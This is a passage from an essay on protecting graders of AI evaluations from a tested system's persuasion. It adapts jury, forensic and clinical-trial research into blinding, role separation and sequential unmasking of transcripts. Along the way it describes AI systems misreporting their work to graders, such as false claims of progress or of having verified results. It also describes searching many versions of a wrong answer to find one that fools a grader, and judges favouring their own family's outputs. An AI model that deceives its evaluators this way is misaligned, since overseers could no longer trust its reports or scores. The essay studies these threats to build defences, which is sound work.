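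Before any discussion, student jurors who had heard lawyers question only the scientists' backgrounds rated the scientist with the flawed study slightly more credible than the other, at 4.9 against 4.6 out of 6. Students who had also heard the flaws pointed out rated the two about equally. Even so, verdicts in both groups leaned on average towards the side with the sounder study. The jurors seem to have learned something from the content of the testimony, but less than one would hope given that the flawed study had no control group.

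Legal training doesn't seem to solve the problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* reports that judges and lawyers, like juries, are poor at evaluating the quality of expert evidence.

People may also recognise that evidence is weak without changing their decision. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) gave people short criminal cases in which the defence cited a study of false memories with either about 10 or about 1,000 participants. In one experiment, readers with doctorates rated their confidence in the smaller study at 43 out of 100 and in the larger at 70, while readers without doctorates rated them at 53 and 68. Yet the size of the study did not change how guilty either group thought the suspect was. Whether the study was a first result, a replication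 or a meta-analysis (which combines many studies) also made no difference to judgements of guilt.

This may have been reasonable, because even good research showing that suggestive questioning can distort memory is weak evidence about whether a particular witness is wrong. But a grader could unreasonably make the same separation by marking a system's evidence as weak under one rubric heading and still passing the run overall. Evaluators should check whether graders' overall verdicts follow from the weaknesses they record.

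### What this predicts for graders

The two-route account suggests when a system's self-description should matter most. A simple model makes the prediction more precise. Let q be the chance that a grader manages to check a failed run properly, and assume that the self-description has no influence when this happens. When the grader can't check the run, let a be the chance of passing it after a plain description, and b the chance after a persuasive one. The persuasion effect is then

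(1 − q) × (b − a).

Suppose a is 50% and b is 80%. Persuasion then raises the false positive rate by 3 percentage points if the grader can check 90% of runs, and by 18 points if it can check only 40%. An evaluator who tested the grader on easy tasks would badly underestimate this effect on hard ones.

Three things should lower q and so increase the effect: harder tasks, a larger gap in skill between system and grader, and less time.

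Persuasion should affect graders more when the work is harder to check, which can differ greatly from how hard it was to do. The forensic studies support this prediction for people, since context affected examiners most on difficult comparisons. The evidence from AI graders is thin. In the experiments by Hwang and colleagues, the appeal to consistency moved GPT-3.5-turbo most on competition problems, but this result covers only one judge and one technique, and the problem sets differed in more than difficulty. A better test would sort tasks by how accurately the grader marks them without any self-description from the system being evaluated, then compare the persuasion effect between the easy and hard groups.

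The prediction about skill has partial support. Hwang and colleagues found that very small judges were the easiest to sway, but among larger judges, extra size did not reliably help. These comparisons varied only the judge. To test the effect of the skill gap itself, researchers would also have to vary the ability of the system being judged while keeping the judge constant. None of the experiments described so far did this.

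A system can mislead graders who are at least as skilled as it is. Wen and colleagues trained a small model that misled hurried graders about questions that careful readers could answer.

The evidence that time pressure makes judges easier to mislead is strongest for LLM judges, if a judge's reasoning budget counts as its time. In *Gaming the Judge*, a larger budget made Claude Sonnet 4 harder to mislead. The evidence for people is less direct because Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit.

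One finding that fits the two-route account poorly comes from *Gaming the Judge*, where false claims of progress misled the language models acting as judges even though they had screenshots to check the claims against. This could be explained as a lack of motivation, but it's not clear what motivation means for a language model.

More troublingly, the judges tested by Brown and colleagues often reached the right conclusion and then deferred to a supposed expert's note. In the model above, a judge who successfully checks the work is no longer influenced by what others say. If judges can check the work and still defer, giving them more skill or time will not be enough. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with a tested system's own claims to see whether judges defer to those too.

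### Reasons to trust jurors more

Relying on cues is often sensible. A person who can't follow an argument about liver disease should give some weight to the speaker's 45 published articles on cancer, though a person who can follow it has less need to. The jurors in the 1996 experiment behaved roughly this way, but they probably gave the credentials too much weight, since both scientists were qualified. Gittings and colleagues similarly note that an expert's possible bias, such as from being hired by one side, is relevant to a careful assessment of the testimony.

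Mock trials also leave out much of what helps real jurors. The 1996 video had no cross-examination, several of the other studies used students or short written cases, and nobody's freedom depended on the answers. According to Cooper and colleagues, jurors in long civil trials have told researchers that the evidence was difficult but manageable. This is weak evidence that they understood it, since jurors who had misunderstood the testimony might well say the same.

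Real juries also deliberate. In *Science in the Jury Box*, mock jurors understood DNA evidence moderately well, and better after discussing it. Salerno and colleagues had 32 six-person juries discuss their PCB case for up to half an hour. They concluded that discussion made jurors' verdicts more accurate only if the jurors had heard about the flaws in the weaker study. The published averages support this less clearly, because accuracy rose by about 1.2 points on a 22-point scale whether or not jurors had heard about the flaws. Discussion did widen the credibility gap between the two scientists more when jurors had heard about the flaws.

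Only 13 of these 32 juries agreed on the verdict that the sounder study supported. Juries were more likely to reach that verdict when the members who favoured it also discussed cues such as the experts' credentials and pay. Such cues can therefore help a group reach the right answer if the people using them already understand the evidence. Similarly, discussion among graders does not replace having at least one grader who can check the run.

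### Where the comparison fails

An expert who misleads a court risks losing future work and professional standing. A tested system has no career to protect, and what it writes in one run usually has no consequences for it in the next. Jurors can also learn something about an expert from a doctorate or 45 published articles, because these take years of work, whereas a system can claim to have checked its work thoroughly without having checked anything.

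A witness also testifies once, to a jury the witness may know little about, whereas a system can produce as many versions of its account as its computing power allows. If each version of a wrong answer has an independent 10% chance of convincing the grader, the chance that at least one of 20 versions would succeed is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The system would still need to find out which version to submit, for instance by testing them on a model that judges much as the grader does. Training on human approval can also make a system's wrong answers more convincing, without any such search.

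Graders are better off than jurors in other ways. *The Impact of Expert Witness Knowledge on Perceived Credibility* notes that jurors get little or no opportunity to ask an expert for clarification. A grader can reread the transcript, run the program and inspect the files it left behind. A court also has to hear experts to learn what they found, but an evaluator can often give graders a system's work without the system's account of it.

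## Blinding: withholding what the grader does not need

The simplest way to protect a grader from misleading information is to withhold it, but some of it may also help the grader. Fingerprint examiners have the same problem. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* lists what an examiner needs to know when searching a database for a mark: the object it came from, its position on that object, the type of surface, and the method that made it visible. The examiner doesn't need the suspect's criminal history or alibi.

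*Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* helps explain the difference with a model in which an examiner declares a match when two prints look similar enough. Knowing what surface a print was left on helps the examiner judge how similar the prints are. Knowing that the suspect has confessed may only lower the similarity the examiner requires, which produces more true matches but also more false ones. Similarly, a grader who hears that a system is very capable may accept weaker evidence of capability.

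### Case managers and second examiners

*Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* (Thompson, 2018) describes two ways to blind an examiner. In the case manager model, one person in the laboratory knows everything about the case and gives the examiner only what the analysis requires. In blind re-examination, the first examiner may know the context, but a second examiner repeats the key judgements without it. Thompson's project also covered sequential unmasking, which the next section explains.

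*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* describes how the firearms section of the Houston Forensic Science Center uses blind verification. The second examiner can normally read the first examiner's notes and conclusions, but for a blind verification, managers choose the case and withhold both. The two examiners discuss their results only after the section manager has documented them.

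Hiding the first examiner's conclusion from the second seems to matter a great deal. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* cites the only study of the question in firearms examination, which found that the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner was blind. If informed examiners disagreed in 2% of cases, for example, blind ones would disagree in about 9%. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status.

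A blind second examiner still misses some errors. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* studied examiners who had wrongly ruled out 8.8% of true matches. It estimated that an independent examiner would have contradicted 81% of these errors and repeated the rest. Part of this benefit arose because a few examiners made a disproportionate share of the errors, so a randomly chosen colleague was likely to be more accurate. An evaluator who asks the same LLM judge twice does not get this part of the benefit.

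### What blinding changes in clinical trials

Clinical trials provide better measurements, because in some of them a blinded and an unblinded assessor judged the same patients. Hróbjartsson, in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, considers this more reliable than comparing blinded trials with unblinded ones, which may also differ in size and quality. For outcomes with two possible values, such as relapse or no relapse, the usual measure is

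ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio from unblinded assessors ÷ odds ratio from blinded assessors.

A ratio below 1 means that the unblinded assessors made the treatment look better. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* collects the results for outcomes that require judgement, and each result comes from one review of such trials.

| Type of outcome | Measure | Unblinded compared with blinded | 95% confidence interval |
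|---|---|---|---|
| Two possible values | Ratio of odds ratios | 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Rating scale | Difference in standardised effect | −0.23 | −0.40 to −0.06 |
| Time until an event | Ratio of hazard ratios | 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.93 |

The first row means that unblinded assessors exaggerated odds ratios by 36% on average. For rating scales, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* found an average exaggeration of 68%, but with only 16 trials the interval runs from 14% to 230%. An update by Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues, with 66 trials and 9,451 patients, found a smaller average exaggeration of 29%.

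A bias of this size takes very few wrong judgements. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), the source of the 36% figure, reports that unblinded assessors misclassified a median of only 3% of patients per trial. Suppose a trial gives 100 patients a drug and 100 a placebo, and blinded assessors find that 15 and 20 of them relapse. The odds ratio is (15/85) ÷ (20/80), or 0.71. If unblinded assessors reclassify three patients in each group in the drug's favour, the counts become 12 and 23, and the odds ratio falls by 35% to 0.46, even though the two sets of assessors agree on 97% of patients. When evaluators compare two AI models, high agreement between blinded and unblinded graders therefore does not prove that knowing the model made no difference.

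The evidence is mixed. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* also pooled studies that compared blinded trials with unblinded ones, and found practically no difference (a ratio of 1.01). Those studies mixed outcomes that require judgement with objective ones, which leave assessors little room for bias. *The impact of blinding on trial results* finds that unblinded assessors probably exaggerate benefits. The certainty of this finding is moderate for comparisons within trials and low for comparisons between trials.

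None of these figures estimates the effect on graders of AI systems. The assessors knew which treatment a patient had received and may have hoped it worked, but they weren't reading text produced by the treatment they were assessing.

Patients can, however, reveal their treatment group to assessors. *Study Protocol*, the plan for a trial of a capsule for slipped discs, keeps assessors physically apart from the treatment team and has staff remind patients before each assessment not to reveal their group. At the end, assessors guess each patient's group, and the researchers compare their accuracy with the 50% expected by chance. All 18 trials with assessor-rated outcomes in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* reported blinded assessors, but five did not report how they had kept them blind.

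### Three roles for an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation could divide the work among an operator, an editor and a grader. The operator runs the tasks and is the only one who communicates with the system. The editor turns each transcript into a grading file, following rules the evaluator wrote before the first run. The grader receives that file, the task and the marking criteria.

A forensic case manager combines the first two roles. Separating them makes sense here because an operator who has spent a day reading a system's explanations is poorly suited to decide which of them count as evidence. The operator should also keep a log of faults in the test environment. The grader needs to know if a website really was down, but should learn it from the log rather than from the system's explanations.

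The editor replaces model names with random codes and shuffles the runs so the grader can't tell which belong together. When the grader compares two answers, the editor should present them in both orders. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Judges Matters* that swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. If the grader has a question about a run, the editor answers it in writing from the record, without asking the system.

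A program can do most of the editing if the rules are mechanical. A person or a language model can handle cases that need judgement, but an editor who reads the system's claims can be swayed by them too. Rules that leave little discretion reduce this risk, and so does having a second editor independently prepare a sample of the same runs.

Small teams may not have enough people for three roles, and sometimes the operator has to grade because the conversation is live. An easier remedy in these cases is blind re-examination, in which a second grader marks a random sample of runs from edited files without seeing the first marks. If the operator's marks are consistently higher than the second grader's, the evaluator has reason to have all the runs marked again.

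This division of roles is an analogy with laboratories and trials, and none of the studies described so far tested it on AI evaluations.

### What to withhold

**The model's name.** A name or label can change the score of identical text. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) gave three LLM judges four documents he had written and changed only the filename shown in the prompt. When the filename credited an AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol marked the documents an average of 0.09 points lower out of 10, Gemini 4 Argon marked them 0.20 lower, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked them 0.12 higher. Some effects on individual documents were larger. Sonnet gave a book excerpt 0.56 points less when the filename named Claude instead of a rival, but gave an exam answer 0.75 points more. Because the bias changes direction from one document to the next, an evaluator can't correct for it.

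Labels can bias scores even when they name no model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) told ten judges that a piece of work was either their own or another language model's. All ten scored work higher when it was labelled as their own, by an average of about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had produced it. Reading the judges' reasons would probably not reveal such effects. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges favoured work attributed to experts over work attributed to other people, and both over work attributed to an LLM, but they almost never mentioned the attribution in their justifications.

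The grader loses very little by not knowing the model's name. A strong model's name does predict success, but a grader who relies on it is judging the model's reputation rather than its work.

**The developer's expectations.** Graders sometimes receive notes about a run from an earlier reviewer or from the developer. Brown and colleagues found that even a hesitant remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run reversed about one in ten of a judge's correct verdicts. Notes asserting that a fault was present had far more effect than notes asking the judge to check for it, and a note that named a source but asserted nothing had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length. An editor can therefore keep the useful part of an expectation by rewriting it as a request to check. If the developer suspects that a model skips the last step of a task, the editor can ask the grader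 to check the last step of every run from every model.

**Earlier scores.** *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which eight LLM judges marked 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt said that the text was a revision and gave a previous score, drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight judges gave lower marks in this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's marks fell by 0.71 points on average, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. On selected tasks, the size of the earlier score seemed to matter much less than its presence. The prompt also gave an attempt number, so the score may not explain the whole effect. Warning the judges to disregard this information did not reduce the drop on the task where the researchers tried it.

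Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that earlier scores can help human graders use a scale consistently. Graded examples of other work can provide the same benefit without revealing anything about the run being graded.

**The system's self-description** can mislead graders when it claims success, as earlier sections described. Withholding it can also remove checkable evidence, such as the two factors that prove a number isn't prime, and directions to the right file. The editor can keep both, for example by replacing "the report is in the results folder and covers every requirement" with a note giving the location. The grader still loses any honest admission of doubt, which could have pointed to a mistake.

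Withholding the **reasoning trace** has greater drawbacks than withholding any other item. It removes the rewritten reasoning that misled judges in *Gaming the Judge*, but most judges there also recognised fewer real successes without the trace. Traces can also reveal cheating. One solution is to give the trace to a separate reviewer who looks only for cheating and has no say in whether the work succeeded. If that reviewer finds a run suspicious, the evaluator should send the grader the suspicious action, but not the reviewer's opinion of it.

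### Judges that prefer their own family

Hiding a model's name doesn't hide its writing, and LLM judges seem to prefer writing from their own model or family. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without names. For each answer they calculated

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it.

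If the other judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it second, the bias is +2. Because every judge ranks the same answer, a model does not score as more biased just for writing better ones. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. When the researchers revealed the names on 200 of the questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15, so hiding the names had not protected against it.

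Judges can also favor answers from other models in their own family. Awuni and colleagues used four families of open models and never let a judge assess its own output. Judges still gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave the same answers. Familiarity may explain much of this. On average, a judge assigned each word or word fragment in its own family's answers about twice the probability it assigned in other families' answers. Allowing for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. *Play Favorites* (2025) found the effect in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges.

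*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have greatly overestimated self-preference. Models tend to judge badly on questions they can't answer themselves, and may pick their own wrong answer simply because they are unsure. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies, replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's. Judges chose the replacement almost as often, and uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average.

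This objection is serious but doesn't explain all of the newer results. A judge that ranks answers at random places each of them in the middle on average. That would make a weak model appear to favour itself, so the small biases of the two Qwen models, whose answers ranked last, may be partly noise. But random ranking would push Claude Opus 5's top-ranked answers down, and Opus ranked them even higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were already near the middle, so noise can't explain its bias of almost three places. Sol may have favoured its own answers because it applied the same medical opinions when judging as when answering, and those opinions could even be right, since the doctors' review of the answers is not complete.

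Evaluators should therefore choose a judge from a different family than the tested system, and from a third family when comparing two systems. Ansari and colleagues recommend using judges from several families and reporting each judge's results separately.

### Deleting, extracting and paraphrasing

An editor can delete the system's remarks, extract only its actions and their results, or have another model paraphrase the text.

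Deletion takes little work and is easy to check, but a deleted claim may still appear elsewhere in the system's files. Popov's experiment shows that even a filename can change a score. Deletion also leaves gaps that make a run harder to follow.

Extraction starts from nothing and adds only what the grader needs. A program can copy each command with its recorded output, then add the end state. This works well for agents that change files or databases, but actions can also contain claims. If an agent emails a customer that the refund has gone through, the email is both part of the work and a claim about it. The editor should show the email next to the payment record. If a language model does the extraction, its output may reflect the agent's view of events, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found with the model they used to analyse transcripts.

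A model's choices can identify it even when it has written nothing. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, the ten models each picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. A simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. Yet the judges did not favour their own selections when these were unlabelled, after the researchers adjusted for quality and excluded two judges that gave at least 81% of their marks on two neighbouring points of the scale. Extraction may therefore remove much of a judge's preference for its own work even when it doesn't make the work anonymous.

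Extraction does not help when the work being graded is an essay or a legal opinion. The remaining option is to paraphrase the work, which only partly hides its author. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) found that a language model's paraphrase moves a text towards the paraphraser's own style, so that ordinary classifiers no longer attribute it to the original author. But *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained classifiers on paraphrased text, and they identified the source model about as well as before paraphrasing. Summarising made identification harder, but a summary also leaves out some of what the grader has to judge. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) cites research that could tell apart even models that differed only in details such as the order of their training data.

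Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether disguising the author makes judges fairer. Replacing just two words in a judge's own wrong answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to prefer it to a correct one. They then had judges paraphrase the competing answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected this to remove more of the bias, but the bias grew. Without a difference in style, the judges apparently chose the answer they agreed with. A judge that shares a system's mistaken belief will accept the mistake in any wording, so paraphrasing can't fix this.

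A more basic weakness of paraphrasing against persuasion is that a good paraphrase preserves meaning. If the system falsely states that it confirmed the date, a faithful paraphrase will repeat the claim. Paraphrasing removes the confident tone, but in *Gaming the Judge* tone misled judges much less than invented progress did. The neutral wording could even make the claim more believable, because it reads like an independent report. The editor should at least attribute every such statement to the system, or leave it out if the record contains nothing to check it against.

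A paraphraser can also change the work. If it corrects a faulty step in a proof, the grader will credit the tested system with the correction. In Mahbub and Feng's study, people compared 500 answers before and after the two-word replacement and judged the quality equal, but a full paraphrase changes far more. Evaluators should use full paraphrasing only when style is not part of what they are testing, and should have someone compare a sample of paraphrases with the originals.

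### What "double-blind" means in an AI evaluation

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. Isaac, Messing and Lum describe the method in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). Normally, either the evaluator sends its test questions to the developer's system or the developer gives the evaluator the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The pilot instead put both the questions and the weights in a secure computing environment, where the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions.

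The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that built the software. OpenMined adds that Google could not see the model's responses either. The evaluators were AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

This secrecy protects the evaluation from a problem that blinding a grader can't fix. If a developer trains a model on the test questions, even a fully blinded grader will give it an undeserved high score. But the secrecy is only between the two organisations. The grader still sees the model's name and words, so a model could still describe a wrong answer persuasively.

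The term has caused similar confusion in medicine, where Hróbjartsson calls it ambiguous. Evaluators can avoid this confusion by stating who did not know what. For example, they can state that the developer never saw the questions and that the graders saw neither the model's name nor its closing messages.

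## Sequential unmasking: fixing a judgement before the system is heard

Blinding works for information a grader doesn't need, such as the model's name. It works less well for a reasoning trace, which can mislead a grader but can also explain a puzzling run. Fingerprint examiners have the same difficulty with a suspect's print, which they need to make a comparison. Sequential unmasking delays such material instead of withholding it. The examiner records a judgement before seeing each new piece of information, so the record shows what that information changed.

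### From DNA samples to a general method

The method came out of a meeting in Washington in December 2007. Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, worried that DNA analysts often know a suspect's profile while they interpret an unclear sample from a crime scene, and may read the sample to fit. They proposed a fixed order of work:

1. The analyst interprets the crime scene sample alone, deciding which alleles (variants of a DNA marker) it contains, how many people contributed to it, and how likely the test was to miss some alleles. The analyst then writes down which alleles would include or exclude a person as a contributor.
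2. The analyst sees the profile of anyone whose DNA should be in the sample, such as the victim of an assault, and works out what remains for the unknown contributor.
3. The laboratory calculates how common possible contributors are in the population.
4. Only then does the analyst see the suspect's profile.

By the last step, the analyst has committed to a description of the unknown person's DNA and a figure for how rare it is. Krane and colleagues argued that this was practical because in "cold hit" cases laboratories already interpret the sample before there is a suspect to compare it with.

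This version let analysts change their first reading as often as they liked if they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, objected that documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. Their version, Linear Sequential Unmasking, has examiners record how confident they are in each part of the first reading, and it limits later changes. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to their reading but not delete from it. It could also let them revise tentative judgements freely but have a second, blind examiner review any change to a confident one.

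These limits would prevent different errors. In the Mayfield case, the examiner altered five of his seven original features and added five false ones. A ban on deletions would have protected the original seven but allowed the additions. Dror reports that the FBI laboratory has put more emphasis on working in a linear order, partly because of that case.

In 2021 Dror and the psychologist Jeff Kukucka extended the method to fields such as pathology and digital forensics, where examiners often have no suspect's sample to compare. The extended version also aims to reduce ordinary inconsistency between examiners. Laboratories using it rank their information by three criteria and release it in that order.

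### The three criteria and the worksheet

*A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) defines three criteria for deciding what an examiner sees first. Biasing power is how strongly a piece of information pushes an examiner towards a particular conclusion. Objectivity is how little its meaning depends on who reads it. Relevance is how essential it is to the task. Examiners should start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

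*Operation makalu air crash* applies the criteria to identifying crash victims by their teeth. A photograph of the teeth comes before a dental chart because it is more objective. Records of fillings and crowns come before a history of gum disease because they are more relevant. Strongly biasing information, such as relatives' answers to a leading question about a missing tooth, should come late.

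Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned the criteria into a worksheet. For each piece of information, the user notes its source and rates its biasing power, subjectivity and irrelevance from 1 to 5. Information with low ratings can be revealed early. The user also explains the ratings and plans how to limit any harm. In that order, the suggested ratings are 1, 3 and 1 for a crime scene sample; 4, 4 and 1 for a suspect's sample; and 5, 3 and 5 for a confession. Laboratories can set cut-offs above which an examiner never sees the information, but Quigley-McBride and colleagues do not specify the values.

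Another example is a fingerprint database search, whose ranking of candidates can bias an examiner. A second analyst runs the search and shuffles the candidates. The examiner compares the prints in the shuffled order, records a conclusion, and only then sees the original ranking. An examiner who then changes the conclusion has to document and justify the change.

### An order of release for transcripts

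An evaluator can rate the contents of an AI transcript on the same scale. The ratings below are judgements, and other evaluators might reasonably choose different ones.

| Release | Material | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task and rubric | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | End state, including any final answer | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Actions and observations | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Reasoning trace | 4 | 4 | 3 |
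| 5 | Self-report | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | Identity of the system | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Relevance must act as a cut-off before the other two criteria decide the order. Adding up each row would put the system's identity ahead of its reasoning trace because a name is unambiguous, even though it contributes nothing to judging the work. The grader should learn the system's identity, if at all, only after the scores are final and the grader can no longer change them.

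The rubric comes first because a grader who hasn't decided what counts as success can come to accept whatever the system achieved. The rubric has to include every constraint on the work. Kumar and colleagues had systems revise their answers using feedback from a judge who couldn't see the constraints on those answers. On instruction-following tasks, the answers got worse with each round.

A reference answer needs more care than the rest of the rubric. A grader who has seen it may read it into ambiguous work, much as a fingerprint examiner who has seen a suspect's print may find a match in an unclear one. The grader should therefore record the system's answer before seeing the reference. Reference scores can also bias judges. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026), LLM judges scored models' descriptions of short animations, and their prompts included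 the average human score for each one. An audit concluded that this figure, which human raters had never received, anchored the judges' scores upward.

The grader first sees the end state and can judge whether the files, booking or answer meet the rubric. The actions and observations then show how the system got there, which matters if the rubric gives partial credit or forbids some shortcuts. The reasoning trace comes next because it usually refers to steps the grader has already seen. The closing message and any answers to the evaluator's questions come after that, because in them the system interprets the whole run and can most easily claim success without evidence.

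### When a score may change

At the first scored release, the grader marks each item in the rubric as met, not met or impossible to tell yet, and records a confidence level. After every later release, the same rule applies:

new score = old score, unless the grader names a checkable fact that bears on an item in the rubric and the fact passes the check.

The fact used to justify changing a score may come from the reasoning trace or the self-report, but the grader has to check it against something other than the system's own claims. A log records the old and new scores, the release that prompted the change, the fact, and how the grader checked it. If the grader had been confident in the old score, a second grader reviews the fact without knowing whether it would raise or lower the score.

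Dror and colleagues limited the number or kind of changes an examiner could make. The rule here instead limits the reasons for a change, which seems better suited to capability evaluations. A cap on the number of changes would block a correct revision once the grader had reached it, while still permitting a few baseless ones.

The rule also makes deference visible. Several judges tested by Brown and colleagues worked out the right verdict, then abandoned it because a supposed expert disagreed. If the first score were recorded, the log would show such a change with no fact listed beside it, and the evaluator could reverse it.

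The grader checks admissions of failure, like claims of success, against the record of the system's actions. If a system reports that it never ran the tests, the grader lowers the score only if the record contains no test run and the rubric required one.

If nobody available can check the fact, the score stays as it was, but the evaluator should list the run as unresolved and publish the result with such runs counted as failures and with them counted as passes. If a system passed 60 of 100 runs and five of its failures are unresolved, its success rate lies between 60% and 65%. A company that relies on a low score to justify a release should use the higher figure.

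### Why the system should be heard

An evaluator could avoid the persuasive material by reading only the system's actions and observations. The best reason to read the rest is that graders and reference answers are sometimes wrong, and a capable system may have the correct answer.

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, supplied by experts in each area. They asked for numerical answers, partly so that an LLM judge wouldn't have to decide whether two formulas were equivalent. At first they marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. After rechecking and consulting the experts, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and in each of these cases Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. Astra's final score, with web access, was 49 out of 50.

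*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also found broken evaluations when experts re-graded leading physics benchmarks.

The stronger the system, the more likely a disagreement with the reference comes from a mistake in the reference. Suppose 8% of reference answers are wrong, and the system's mistakes are independent of them. If the system is right 98% of the time, it is right in about 80% of its disagreements with the reference. If it is right only half the time, the figure is about 7%. An evaluator who never revisits the reference will therefore underestimate the strongest systems most.

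One problem in *TheoPhysEval* shows how the revision rule could handle such a dispute. It concerns a model of a black hole in four dimensions, and a published paper solves a similar problem in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 wrongly used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Suppose the human expert had made the same mistake in the reference solution and Astra had not. The grader would compare Astra's number with the reference and confidently mark it wrong. Astra's script, released next, might give no obvious reason to change the score. But if Astra had stated in its reasoning trace that a particular coefficient is different in four dimensions, the grader could check the reference solution and find the five-dimensional coefficient there. A physicist who hadn't seen Astra's answer could then redo that step. If the physicist confirmed the error, the evaluator would correct the reference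 and mark every system's answer again.

Now suppose Astra had written only that it had verified its result by three independent methods and was certain of it. Astra would not have identified an error in the reference, so the score would stay the same. If the record contained the three calculations, the grader could rerun them. Even then, their agreement might show only that Astra had solved its equations correctly, and the grader would still need to know whether they were the right equations.

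Astra can also be wrong when it challenges a problem. Without web access, it rejected two solvable problems as impossible. A grader who deferred to Astra because of its record would have accepted both rejections. The revision rule would have required Astra to point to a contradiction that the grader could confirm.

In the actual study, Astra's differing answers were enough to prompt a second look, and the experts found the errors. A system's explanation helps mainly by showing the checker where to look, which saves time when a solution is many pages long. It can also settle what an answer means. Chandra and colleagues found two problems that left some conventions unspecified, and adjusted the marking to accept the conventions they saw in the runs. In such cases, the system could state which convention it used, and a checker could verify it.

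Rechecking only the failures can raise a score but never lower it. Evaluators should also recheck a sample of the passes, in case a wrong answer passed because the reference was faulty.

### Whether this is blinding

Researchers relate sequential unmasking to blinding in different ways. *Sequential Unmasking* (Houck, 2022) presents the method as a way to reimagine conventional blind testing for forensic work. Krane and colleagues defended it as equivalent to the blind procedures that other sciences use. Dror and colleagues contrast it with tools that withhold information from examiners, because it only delays biasing information that is relevant to the task.

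The grader records the first score before seeing any of the later releases of information, but has read the system's account by the time they record the last one. Calling the final score "blinded" would therefore mislead readers. It is better to publish the score recorded after each release, so that readers can see how much the system's own words changed it.

### How good the evidence is

Critics questioned the evidence from the start. In a published comment on the 2008 proposal, the biologist Jeffrey Wells wrote that nobody knew how often DNA analysts were biased, so there would be no way to tell whether the new procedure had helped. Brent Ostrum, a Canadian document examiner, reviewed the studies that Krane and colleagues cited in reply. He found that several had tested only students and that the studies of professionals had conflicting results, and he warned against trying to fix a problem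 before understanding it.

Krane and colleagues answered that some of those students were trained or working examiners, that such bias is universal, and that the remedy had "virtually no cost". They concluded, "When in doubt, sequentially unmask." This is a reasonable argument for an easy and harmless precaution. But most of the studies in dispute asked whether context biases examiners, and even clear evidence that it does would not show that releasing the context later solves the problem.

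In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) tested that more directly. They had 308 people, most with no experience of such work, assess how likely a fictional rapist was to reoffend. Participants first scored the man on a standard risk scale, then decided how closely to follow its result. One group never received irrelevant details about the case, another received them before using the scale, and a third received them afterwards. The irrelevant details biased people's assessments, and delaying them did not reduce the bias. The data were about 23 times more likely if the details caused bias than if they did not, and about 6 times more likely if delay made no difference than if it helped.

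Kukucka and Adele Quigley-McBride criticised the test because the expanded method would have excluded irrelevant details altogether. They also objected that the researchers had told participants the correct result of the scale, which never happens in real cases. Oberlader and Verschuere replied in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025) that forensic psychologists often can't exclude irrelevant details because they have little guidance on what is relevant. They agreed that future studies should test the other parts of the method, such as documenting changes.

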